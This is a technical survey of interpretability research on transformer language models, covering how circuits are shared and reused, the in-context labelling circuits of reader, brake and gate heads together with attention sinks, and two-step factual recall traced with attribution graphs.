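where dᵢ is the share of the matrix that the circuit keeps and t is the geometric mean of these shares. For two circuits that keep 2 and 18 per cent, t is 6 per cent, so the first mask is multiplied by 3 and the second by ⅓.

The other reason was interference, since a weight that one circuit needs can disrupt another. The algorithm therefore merges masks one matrix at a time, and only if every detector's F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, stays within 0.02 of what it was with separate circuits. It merges circuits in pairs, then merges the pairs, and so on. If a later merge fails, the smaller groups keep the masks they already share.

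To transcribe a syllable, the program uses another circuit to determine whether the consonant or the vowel comes first. The merged detectors then identify the two sounds, and the program puts them in that order. The transcription was correct 64.8 per cent of the time, compared with 66.0 per cent when the 39 circuits ran separately. At least some of the sounds shared a merged mask in 99.5 per cent of the matrices, and all of them did in 30.3 per cent.

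A merged mask contains the weights of every circuit in the group, so these percentages measure how well each circuit works when the others' weights are present. They don't show that the original circuits used the same weights. The new ability comes from a program that joins separate outputs. No detector uses another's result, as a later stage in the pipeline picture would.

### Fine-tuning an existing circuit

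A model can also reuse a circuit after further training. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied entity tracking, or keeping track of facts about the things in a text. Their prompts place seven objects in seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F", then ask what one box contains. Llama-7B was right 66 per cent of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic were right 82 per cent of the time, although their extra training did not involve boxes.

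Using path patching, the researchers found a circuit of 72 heads in Llama-7B. Its earlier heads work out the position of the right object in the text and pass it to the last token. The final group of heads uses the position to attend to the object and copy it. The researchers then kept the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model and replaced the output of every other head with its average:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model | The 72 heads | Ratio |
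|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random sets of the same size scored 1 per cent at most. In the two arithmetic models, the old circuit alone did better than the full original Llama-7B, so fine-tuning had improved heads that were already doing the task. Patching activations from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B also improved its answers, and the researchers traced the gain mainly to better information about position. Fine-tuning also added heads to the circuit. A new search in the arithmetic models found circuits of 175 heads, including most of the original 72.

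Wang, Hu and colleagues reached a different conclusion about fine-tuning. On mathematical tasks, the connections in their circuits changed two to three times as much as the components, relative to the initial number of each. They argue that the earlier result holds only for tasks a model can already do fairly well, whereas their models began with 16 to 40 per cent accuracy on most tasks. The type of test may also matter, because Prakash and colleagues kept or removed whole heads with all their connections, so they could not have seen whether fine-tuning had changed which connections mattered.

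### Consistency and specificity

All these studies treat shared parts as a sign that tasks share a method. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) object that some parts may appear in every circuit because the model cannot do anything without them. They propose that a circuit should also be specific to its task and consistent, meaning that mostly the same parts matter from one example of the task to the next.

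They tested both on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. The five models, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, had 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers scored every part of the model and kept the top 10 per cent as that example's circuit Cᵢ. The task's circuit S contains the parts that appear in at least half of the example circuits. Reuse measures consistency:

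reuse = average over examples of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

If each example circuit has 20 parts and 15 of them are typically in S, reuse is 75 per cent.

Necessity compares ablating the task's circuit with ablating a random set of other parts, matched in number and type:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without S) / normal accuracy

Specificity compares the circuits of different tasks. For a task A,

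specificity gap = accuracy lost on A without A's circuit − average accuracy lost on A without another task's circuit

Suppose a model normally gets 90 per cent of additions right. Removing a random set lowers this to 80 per cent, removing the addition circuit lowers it to 20 per cent, and removing another task's circuit lowers it to 25 per cent on average. Necessity is then (80 − 20) / 90, or 0.67, but the specificity gap is only (90 − 20) − (90 − 25), or 5 percentage points. The addition circuit is clearly important for addition, but other tasks' circuits are, on average, almost as important for it.

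The researchers did everything twice, once with whole attention heads and MLP blocks as the parts and once with individual MLP neurons. They scored the parts with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), a method that changes how the gradient is calculated:

| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
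| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of whole components were consistent, but with EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as ablating the task's own circuit. Neuron circuits were much more task-specific, but the neurons that recurred across examples made up only a small part of each example's circuit. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros produced the same pattern.

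The circuits depended more on the method used to find them than on the task. Circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 when EAP-IG found both, while the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23.

The researchers also split each pair of component circuits into the parts they share and the parts that only one of them has. Ablating the shared parts did the most damage on every task except addition. For most tasks, ablating the exclusive parts harmed other tasks at least as much as the circuit's own. But ablating the parts exclusive to the addition circuit reduced accuracy by 95 per cent on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks, so a few component circuits do contain parts specific to their task.

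The neuron circuit for indirect objects failed, since ablating it left accuracy unchanged. The researchers repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split a model's activity into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across the indirect object examples did not hurt performance, but ablating each example's own top features made the right name far less probable. The researchers conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name vary from example to example. On most measures the feature circuits resembled the neuron circuits, so using features as a finer unit did not make circuits both consistent and specific.

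### What the low specificity depends on

Part of the overlap between component circuits follows from their size. In Gemma 2 2B, each example's circuit has 24 components, and on average at least 20 of these are MLP blocks. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so two circuits with 20 each must share at least 14. Necessity is also hard to measure in this model, because too few MLP blocks remain outside the circuit for a matched random set. But circuit size cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap was between −0.6 and 2.7 points in each of the five models, including the Llama and Qwen models, whose circuits contain many more heads.

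Another possible problem is that a model may hardly work at all without most of its important MLP blocks. If ablating either of two circuits ruins the model's answers, accuracy cannot fall much further, and the gap will be small even if the circuits differ in an important way.

Results from different points in training also suggest that a component can appear consistently in a task's circuits without being part of a method for solving the task. Li and Subramani measured reuse at ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, which was trained on about 4 trillion tokens. They used a stricter rule here, counting a component as reused only if it appeared in 95 per cent of the example circuits. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44 to 67 per cent depending on the task. It then fell, mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens, and was at most 26 per cent on any task for the rest of the main training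 run. In the early period the model was still near chance on addition, the science questions and the colour questions, so the components reused then can hardly have been carrying out a successful method for those tasks.

A final stage of training on selected data raised accuracy on the colour questions from 38 to 98 per cent. Reuse rose to between 30 and 33 per cent on that task but fell to 7 per cent on the indirect-object task, so reuse does not always move in the same direction as a model improves.

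### Building blocks or general machinery

The shared components could be reusable building blocks, each with a definite job that several tasks need, or they could do general processing that any task needs. MLP blocks seem more likely to do general processing. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. These blocks may convert tokens into a form that later layers can use, or supply stored knowledge. Because of superposition, two tasks can also use the same block for unrelated features, without sharing any computation.

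The other three shared components were attention heads. One was an attention sink, and another attended strongly to the tokens relevant to the task, such as the digits in addition and the names in the indirect object task. Li and Subramani describe such heads as general-purpose, but retrieving the relevant token is also a specific function. They acknowledge that reuse could be a strength, since a component that works in many contexts may help the model generalise.

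The colour experiment is better evidence for building blocks than any count of shared parts, because changing one group of heads affected a later group in a predicted way. The experiment tested only attention heads, so the finding about MLP blocks does not contradict it. However, it covered only one pair of tasks in one model, and both tasks end by copying a word from the prompt.

That last step can make two tasks look more alike than they are. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) notes this problem in its own results. Heads chosen on symbolic prompts also affected answers to prompts in ordinary language, but both kinds of prompt called for "yes" or "no", so the shared heads might combine evidence or only prepare the answer.

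A test of specificity could separate the two readings if it grouped tasks by the steps they need. Ablating a building block for copying should damage tasks that involve copying and leave others mostly intact, while ablating general machinery should damage them all. The specificity gap cannot distinguish these cases because it averages over all the other tasks, related or not. Some of the data suggest such groups exist. With RelP, the circuits for the three multiple-choice tasks overlapped by 0.46 or more, and the only neuron circuits with substantial overlap were those for the two sets of science questions.

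Counting shared parts can also miss a connection between tasks. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) studied tasks in which a model must move a certain number of steps around a circle of concepts. Activations from one task's circuit could repair the model's performance on another task even when the two circuits shared few neurons. These activations worked better when both tasks required the same movement, so the effect depended partly on the operation the circuits performed, not only on which neurons they used.

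## Learning labels from examples in the prompt

Language models can follow a labelling rule that appears only in their prompt. Suppose a prompt labels "The soup was cold and the waiter rude" as "bar" and "A gorgeous evening with old friends" as "foo". After a dozen such examples, the prompt gives a new complaint, and the model should answer "bar". The model has to match the new sentence to other complaints, because the sentence has not appeared before and ordinary induction would have nothing to match. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters do this. The parts involved mostly resemble those of smaller circuits, but there are far more of them.

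### Task vectors and function vectors

Earlier studies had found that a prompt with examples leaves a compact description of the task in the residual stream. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used 18 simple tasks, with examples such as "France → Paris". They ran a model on several examples and an unrelated query, and saved the residual stream at the last arrow in a middle layer. When they patched this "task vector" into a prompt with no examples, only a new query and an arrow, the model kept about 80 to 90 per cent of its usual accuracy. In another test, the prompt's examples paired each list with its last item, but the patched vector came from a task where the answer was the first item. The model gave the first item 78 per cent of the time.

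Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar vector from particular attention heads. In the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, they looked for heads whose average output on a task restored the right answer after they shuffled the answers in the examples. They then summed the average outputs of the ten best heads to get the function vector. Adding it to prompts without examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent.

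Neither method shows how the model builds the vector or how later layers use it. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a linear combination of the examples.

Most of the heads that carry function vectors are not induction heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two kinds in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The top 2 per cent of heads on each measure did not overlap at all in seven models and overlapped by only 5 to 15 per cent in the others. Ablating the function-vector heads clearly lowered accuracy on tasks with ten examples. In models above 1 billion parameters, ablating induction heads did no more damage than ablating random heads, as long as the top function-vector heads were left intact. However, in most models induction heads mattered more for the drop in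 loss between early and late tokens. This fits Şahin and colleagues' argument that the drop mainly reflects copying.

In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps models develop the later mechanism. Induction may not be necessary, though, since Şahin and colleagues' models learned such tasks with very little copying.

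### A key and a value at each label

In the task with "foo" and "bar", the answer does appear in the prompt, so the model can look it up. Gao and Gao describe the residual stream at each label token as a slot in a memory. The slot's value is the label itself, and its key is the class of the sentence before it, such as "complaint". The lookup works as follows:

1. In the middle layers, about twenty writer heads attend from each label back to its sentence and write the sentence's class into the slot.
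2. At the last arrow, query heads write the class of the new sentence.
3. In the upper layers, about ninety reader heads attend from the last arrow to the slots with a matching class and copy their labels. This is K-composition, as in an induction circuit, except that the heads match on a class and not on a token.
4. Copier heads and MLP blocks in the last layers convert much of what the readers collected into logits.
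5. About two dozen brake heads lower the logit of the most recent label. They resemble the negative heads in GPT-2 small.

To separate keys from values, the researchers used "twin" prompts, which are identical except for one planned change. They patched activations from one twin into the other and measured the change in the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other label. A margin of 1.3 nats makes the right label about 3.7 times as likely as the other. For Qwen3-4B, the model they studied most closely, patching the eight sharpest readers' keys or values at the label tokens had these effects:

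| Change to the prompt | Total effect (nats) | Keys only | Values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "foo" and "bar" exchanged throughout | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| One sentence replaced with one of the other class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |

Exchanging the labels changed the answer through the values, and changing a sentence's class changed it through the keys. When the researchers replaced a sentence with another of the same class and length, the margin moved by only 0.08 nats, so the effect depends on the sentence's class. Patching the keys and values at every label token in every layer reproduced the −7.18 exactly, but Gao and Gao prove that this would happen in any transformer, even an untrained one, so only the patches limited to some layers or heads are informative.

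The writer heads are harder to identify. The top twenty together account for 64 to 92 per cent of the effect, but none accounts for more than 5 per cent, and ablating six of them did no more damage than ablating six random heads from the same layers. Better evidence that the slots matter comes from classes that the model never learned to use, such as whether a word has an even number of letters. When the researchers added a class direction to both the slots and the query, accuracy on these prompts rose from 50 to 71 per cent. Adding it to only one of the two had almost no effect.

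Two query heads account for much of the query's effect in step 2. Replacing the query with a sentence of the other class lowered the margin by 1.33 nats, and patching just these two heads reproduced 0.53 of that. Patching random pairs of heads from the same layers reproduced less than 0.05. The two heads' output changes with the class of the query. Gao and Gao compare it to a function vector, but a function vector describes a task and works for many queries.

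### Attention sinks as a default

Most text contains no list of labelled examples, so the reader heads usually have nothing to copy. They then attend to a sink, a token that receives a head's unneeded attention. Sinks are usually among the first few tokens, which all later positions can attend to. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) named these tokens. In the paper's tests on a long text, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it could attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it could attend to the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered much more than their content.

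Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that some tasks require an attention sink. In one such task, an attention layer must output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a trigger and output zero everywhere else. If the layer attended to ordinary tokens when there was no trigger, its output would be zero only if their values were close to zero, and then it could not output their average at the trigger. So away from the trigger, it has to put nearly all its attention on a token without content, such as a marker at the start of the text. With several layers, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer does this at some position.

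Attention sinks form because softmax requires attention weights to add up to one. Ran-Milo shows that a layer without this requirement can solve the same task with no sink. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), models with up to 1 billion parameters formed no sinks when each attention weight came from a separate sigmoid function. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists other designs that reduce or remove sinks, including gates that scale a head's output.

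A head that attends to a sink can still add something to the residual stream. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found two kinds of sink in image models. Some have a value close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing, while others have a value of normal size, which the head adds at many positions. In Qwen3-4B, the sink is the first token of the prompt. Its value matters, because replacing it with the value from another prompt lowered the margin by 1.50 nats. So when the readers fall back on the sink, they still add something to the residual stream, but it does not favour a particular label.

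### A repeated label opens the memory

The model gave the right label about 20 per cent of the time with one example per class, 60 to 80 per cent with two, and 96 per cent with six. Gao and Gao found that much of this improvement depends on whether any label in the prompt has occurred twice.

Sixteen duplicate-token heads in layers 1 to 9 detect repeated labels, and other heads pool this information at the last arrow. There it lies along a single direction in the residual stream, called the gate. The stream's position along the gate was about +18 when labels repeated and −21 when they were all different. Ablating the sixteen heads moved it from +18 to about 0, roughly half of the difference, while ablating sixteen random heads moved it by at most 0.7. The source of the other half is unknown.

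The gate works mainly by making the sink less attractive to the readers. Suppose a prompt has N labels, n of which follow a sentence of the query's class. Let L be the attention score of each matching label, S the score of the sink and R the combined weight of all other tokens, and set the score of a non-matching label to 0. By the definition of softmax, the share of attention on the matching labels is

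n · eᴸ / (n · eᴸ + (N − n) + R + eˢ)

Suppose two of four labels match, with L = 2, S = 5 and R = 0. The matching labels then get 9 per cent of the attention, or 61 per cent if the gate lowers S to 2. In the three readers the researchers examined most closely, adding the gate direction lowered the sink's score relative to the matching labels by 1.75 to 3.65. Adding a random direction of the same size changed this relative score by at most 0.2.

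To test the formula on other kinds of prompts, the researchers fitted its constants to each head on prompts with twelve examples, then predicted attention on prompts with one example per class. The median error was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama-3.2-3B. On prompts with eighteen examples the errors were 0.15 and 0.13, and the formula nearly always predicted too much attention. One head put 18 per cent of its attention on six matching labels and 19 per cent on nine, so adding labels mostly spread a fixed share of attention over more of them. It is not clear why the share is fixed.

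The readers also do not account for all of the gate's effect. On prompts with four different labels, adding the gate direction while the duplicate-token heads were ablated raised the margin by 0.58 nats. The gain was still 0.43 nats when the researchers removed the direction from the queries of the twenty strongest readers, so most of the effect reaches the answer by routes the researchers have not identified.

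### Ninety weak readers

The stages run in order, but they form only a loose pipeline, because most are spread over many heads and feed the answer through several routes. Ablating any single reader lowered the margin by at most 0.09 nats, but ablating twenty together lowered it by 0.74, while ablating twenty random heads raised it by 0.02. Ablating 24 brakes raised the margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads. This made the right label more likely on average, but it also made the model favour whichever label came last. The readers attend more to recent labels, and the brakes normally cancel this bias.

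Only part of the readers' effect passes through the copiers. Changing the class of one example's sentence lowered the margin by 1.80 nats. Patching in the outputs of the twenty strongest readers reproduced 1.08 nats of this drop, or 60 per cent. About a quarter of these readers' effect passed through attention heads in the last six layers, about 40 per cent passed through late MLP blocks, and the rest went directly to the logits. The other seventy readers may account for some of the remaining 0.72 nats.

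Gao and Gao attribute the large number of heads to each head's limited output. No head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats requires at least seven. When the query changed class, 14 heads accounted for half of the direct change and 46 for 80 per cent. But this limit is a property of the trained weights, so it doesn't explain why training didn't produce fewer, stronger heads. Limited output is also not the only reason there are so many readers. Ablating 17 of the 20 readers caused a loss of 0.89 nats, and multiplying the output of the remaining three by four reduced that loss only to 0.46, so the 17 must contribute something that the three lack.

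Two other predictions failed or had only weak support. The researchers expected that removing the seven heads with the largest direct contributions would lower the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats, but the measured drop was 0.16, with an uncertainty range that included zero. They also expected fine-tuning on prompts with many examples to strengthen the brakes, because a bias towards recent labels does more harm on such prompts. The brakes stayed about the same, and the readers became about three times as important.

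The complete circuit is large and does not closely match the model. An early version with 79 heads kept about 60 per cent of the margin when the researchers replaced the outputs of all the remaining heads at the last arrow. Adding 110 more heads raised the margin well above the whole model's, from 0.55 to about 1.4 nats with labels such as "foo" and "bar". Gao and Gao regard this as completing the circuit, because most of the heads left out lower the margin. By Wang and colleagues' criterion, however, a circuit that does much better than the model is also unfaithful. The test covers only how the model reads the slots, since all earlier positions ran as usual.

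### What three models have in common

All three models store the label as a value and the class as a key, and all have groups of readers and brakes. The details vary:

| | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the effect of a changed class that twenty readers carry | 60% | 105% | 45% |
| Share of the readers' effect that passes through the last layers | 64% | 63% | none |
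| Heads that write the query's class | two main heads | many | many |

A share can exceed 100 per cent if other parts of the model work against the change. The gate also varies between models. When all the labels in a prompt were different, Llama still answered with a label 67 per cent of the time, and Qwen 10 per cent. In SmolLM3, ablating the duplicate-token heads should have lowered the margin if the circuit worked as proposed, but the margin rose by 0.90 nats, perhaps because those heads also carry other information. The link from these heads to the model's answers therefore holds only in Qwen.

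The circuit also helps explain what happens when labels have their own meanings. On a set of tasks such as labeling sentences about animals and food with the words "animal" and "food", Qwen3-4B had an average margin of 5.40 nats. When the prompt swapped the two labels, the margin was 0.35. Half the sum of these margins, about 2.9, measures how strongly the model follows the examples, and half the difference, about 2.5, measures how strongly it follows the words' usual meanings. Both measures were about 1.1 in the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. In a Qwen3 model with 8 billion, they were 3.9 and 2.9.

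Earlier behavioural studies had found that only large models follow swapped labels. But even the smallest model had readers, brakes and a working gate, so the ability seems to come from a change in the strength of existing parts. The parts also remained after further training. In a version of Qwen3-4B trained to follow instructions, the same 189 heads kept 79 per cent of the model's tendency to follow the examples.

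### The order in which the parts appear

Gao and Gao also tested checkpoints of two OLMo-2 models:

| Ability | OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated label | by 21 billion tokens | by 42 billion |
| Giving no label when none repeats | between 315 and 839 billion | by 42 billion |
| Finding a label by class | never | by 630 billion |

They conclude that each part forms after the parts it depends on. The evidence for this is limited because neither model shows the whole sequence. The larger model already had the first two abilities at its first checkpoint, and the smaller one never learned the third. They also tested each checkpoint on only thirty prompts.

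To find out why a gate forms, the researchers trained small four-layer transformers with 3.4 million parameters from scratch. Each sentence was three made-up words that shared exactly one class, and the labels changed in every prompt. The models learned to store classes at the label tokens and read them with one or two heads in the last layer, so this method does not always need a large population of heads. But no gate formed when the examples always predicted the right label, whether or not any label repeated.

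The researchers then changed the training data so that the examples predicted the answer only if labels repeated. Otherwise, the correct answer was a random label that had not yet appeared in the prompt. Four of five models learned this task, and all four developed a direction that separated the two kinds of prompt. Their margins were about 9 nats with repeated labels and 2 without. In two of these models, pushing a prompt with repeated labels along this direction lowered the margin to about 1, far more than a random push did. In the other two, the same push had little effect, but pushing in the opposite direction raised the margin on prompts without repeated labels.

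A gate can therefore form because looking up a label is sometimes a mistake. A gate may also form for this reason in training on ordinary text, but the experiment does not test that.

### How varied data decides which circuit forms

The two mechanisms that Yin and Steinhardt compared can also compete within one small network. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K different Markov chains. Each chain is a table of probabilities for moving between ten states. Given a sequence from one chain, the model has to predict the next state.

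It can do this in two ways. A statistical induction head finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed them, which also works for chains that were not in the training data. A "task recognition head" instead works out which training chain produced the sequence and recalls its table from the weights. Attention and the MLP block in the first layer turn each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ, and attention in the second layer averages these vectors:

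φ = (1/n) · Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

The second MLP block uses φ and the current state to predict the next state. The average φ is a task vector, and in this case the researchers know where it comes from and how the model uses it. When they patched φ from a chain B sequence into a chain A sequence, the model predicted using B's table.

The number of chains in the training data determined which circuit formed. Below about 94 chains, the model learned to recognise them and never formed an induction head. Between about 94 and 7,000, an induction head formed first, but task recognition later replaced it. Above about 7,000, the induction head should remain indefinitely. The 7,000 figure is estimated from how the delay before replacement grew with the number of chains.

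The first threshold depends on which of the two circuits the model learns faster. With 94 chains, some models formed an induction head early and others never did, though they differed only in their random starting weights. Slowing the learning of the induction circuit roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the model the identity of the chain, which made memorising easier, raised it tenfold. The second threshold seems to exist because the model can store and retrieve only a limited number of tables. Between the two thresholds, memorisation replaces the general circuit because recognising a known chain gives better predictions on the training data than counting within one sequence. In modular addition, the general circuit replaced memorisation because it was more efficient.

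Task vectors can also work for chains the network has not memorised. A simplified network that could not form an induction head learned to predict new chains with the same averaging mechanism. Doing so required enough chains in the training data and a task vector with roughly 100 dimensions, one for each entry in a chain's table.

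## Two-step factual questions: from Dallas to Texas to Austin

Unlike the labelling circuit, which uses only what its prompt contains, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas has to use facts stored in its weights, because the prompt names neither Texas nor Austin. The model could first work out the state and then look up its capital, producing a middle result that researchers can find and replace. It could also have learned to link "Dallas" and "capital" directly to "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, uses both methods to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is".

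### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe their method in *Circuit Tracing*. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps behind one output on one prompt. Most of the graph's nodes are features rather than whole attention heads or MLP blocks.

To find the features, researchers train a transcoder, a network that receives the same input as an MLP block and learns to produce the same output. As in a sparse autoencoder, only a few of its many units are active at once, and these units serve as the features. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

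aₙ = JumpReLU(Eₙ · xₙ)

ŷₙ = D₁ₙ · a₁ + D₂ₙ · a₂ + … + Dₙₙ · aₙ

Here xₙ is the residual stream at layer n, aₙ is the list of feature activities in that layer, and ŷₙ is the reconstructed output of its MLP block. The matrices E and D are learned, and JumpReLU sets every activity below a threshold to zero. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token.

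Replacing all the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a "replacement model", which is only a rough copy. In an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. Researchers therefore correct it separately for each prompt. They add the difference between the real and reconstructed MLP outputs as "error nodes", and they hold the attention patterns and the normalisation at their values in the original model. The corrected version gives exactly the original output, and features now affect one another linearly:

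effect of feature s on feature t = aₛ · wₛₜ

The weight wₛₜ adds up all direct routes from s to t, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. If a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 4 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, it adds 2 to the "Texas" feature's input. These effects are the edges of the graph. Researchers then remove the nodes and edges that barely influence the output, and group similar features by hand.

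The error nodes guarantee the exact match, so the match is weak evidence that the graph is right. These nodes mark where something is missing but don't explain it. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also can't explain why a head attends where it does. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt" again, the graph links the first "Sally" to the predicted "Sally" but leaves out the step an induction circuit depends on, which is matching the second "Aunt" to the first. A graph is therefore a hypothesis, which researchers test by changing features in the original model.

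### Replacing Texas with another state

In the Haiku graph, "Dallas" features activate features related to Texas. Separately, "capital" features activate features that promote the names of capitals in general. Together, the Texas features and these capital-promoting features make "Austin" more likely, partly through other features that promote "Austin" itself.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by inhibiting one group of features at a time, setting their activities to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features also weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the capital-promoting ones, and the model gave other state capitals, mainly Albany and Sacramento. When they inhibited the capital-promoting features instead, the model no longer answered with capitals.

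They then replaced the middle result. From a similar prompt about Oakland they identified features for California, and they activated these in the Dallas prompt while inhibiting the Texas features. They did the same with four other places. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports these results:

| Features activated in place of Texas | Strength | New answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
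| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

Changing the intermediate result changed the final answer to match, as expected if the two steps form a pipeline. A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce "Constantinople". Places that are not US states needed a much stronger intervention, so they may fit this circuit less naturally.

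The graph also has a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", which Lindsey and colleagues call a shortcut. How much this shortcut contributes is unclear. The "Dallas" features stayed active during the swaps and were not enough to keep "Austin" as the answer. But the researchers had set the Texas features to negative values, which probably made "Austin" less likely, so the swaps may understate the shortcut's normal effect.

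The direct connection could also hide steps in between, because a cross-layer feature can do in one step what the model does over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues saw this with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another in a chain, which did not appear in the cross-layer version. For a question about capitals, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones.

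Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes. The Dallas case therefore shows that Haiku can answer in two steps, but not how often it does. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have re-implemented the method, including for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, so other researchers can now look for similar cases in open models.

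### Recall as a sum of partial answers

Even a single fact can reach the output by several routes. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8B. They found four kinds of contribution to the right answer:

- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and promote facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
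- Relation heads attend to "country of" and promote many countries, such as "Italy" and "Spain".
- Mixed heads attend to both and do both jobs.
- MLP blocks at the last position also promote many countries.

Some of these parts depend on only half of the question. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still promotes "basketball". Relation heads promote mostly the same countries for every subject. The model outputs "Italy" because both halves of the question support it.

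Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and the model always subtracts 1.5. The number 12 scores 0.5, while 8 scores −0.5 and 7 scores −1.5. Only multiples of 6 score above zero, although neither circuit tests for divisibility by 6. They speculate that models tend to use such sums because several shallow circuits need fewer steps in sequence than one deep circuit. Their dataset of facts was small and handwritten, but they saw similar mechanisms in several other models.

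A sum of this kind could answer the Dallas question without identifying the state. If "Dallas" promotes "Houston" and "Austin", and "capital" promotes "Sacramento" and "Austin", then "Austin" gets the highest total. The last part of the two-step route in Haiku looks similar, since the Texas and capital-promoting features both push towards "Austin". Haiku finds Texas in an earlier step, but it may then choose the capital largely by adding up the effects of these features.

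Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes in almost every prompt they studied, including simple additions. Researchers can easily miss such routes when they measure only part of a behaviour. Chughtai and colleagues point out that the indirect object circuit explains why GPT-2 small ranks "Mary" above "John", but not why it predicts a name at all, because anything that makes both names more likely cancels out of the difference between their logits.

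### Middle results that arrive too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tried to exclude shortcuts before looking for a middle result. They collected 82,020 two-step questions, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which leads from the song to John Lennon and then to Yoko Ono. They tested six LLaMA and Pythia models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they removed questions that it still answered correctly when part of the text was missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is". This removed 10 to 14 per cent of the questions, although other kinds of shortcut could remain.

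The researchers used a method called Patchscopes to see what a model had worked out at a given point. It copies the internal state at one word into another prompt, which gets the model to name and describe what the state represents. On questions the models answered correctly, the method recovered the middle result, such as "John Lennon" from the state at "Imagine", in 46 to 75 per cent of cases, mostly in early layers. The final answer became readable at the last word in 71 to 86 per cent of cases, usually in later layers. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the middle result first appeared around layer 8 and the answer around layer 17.

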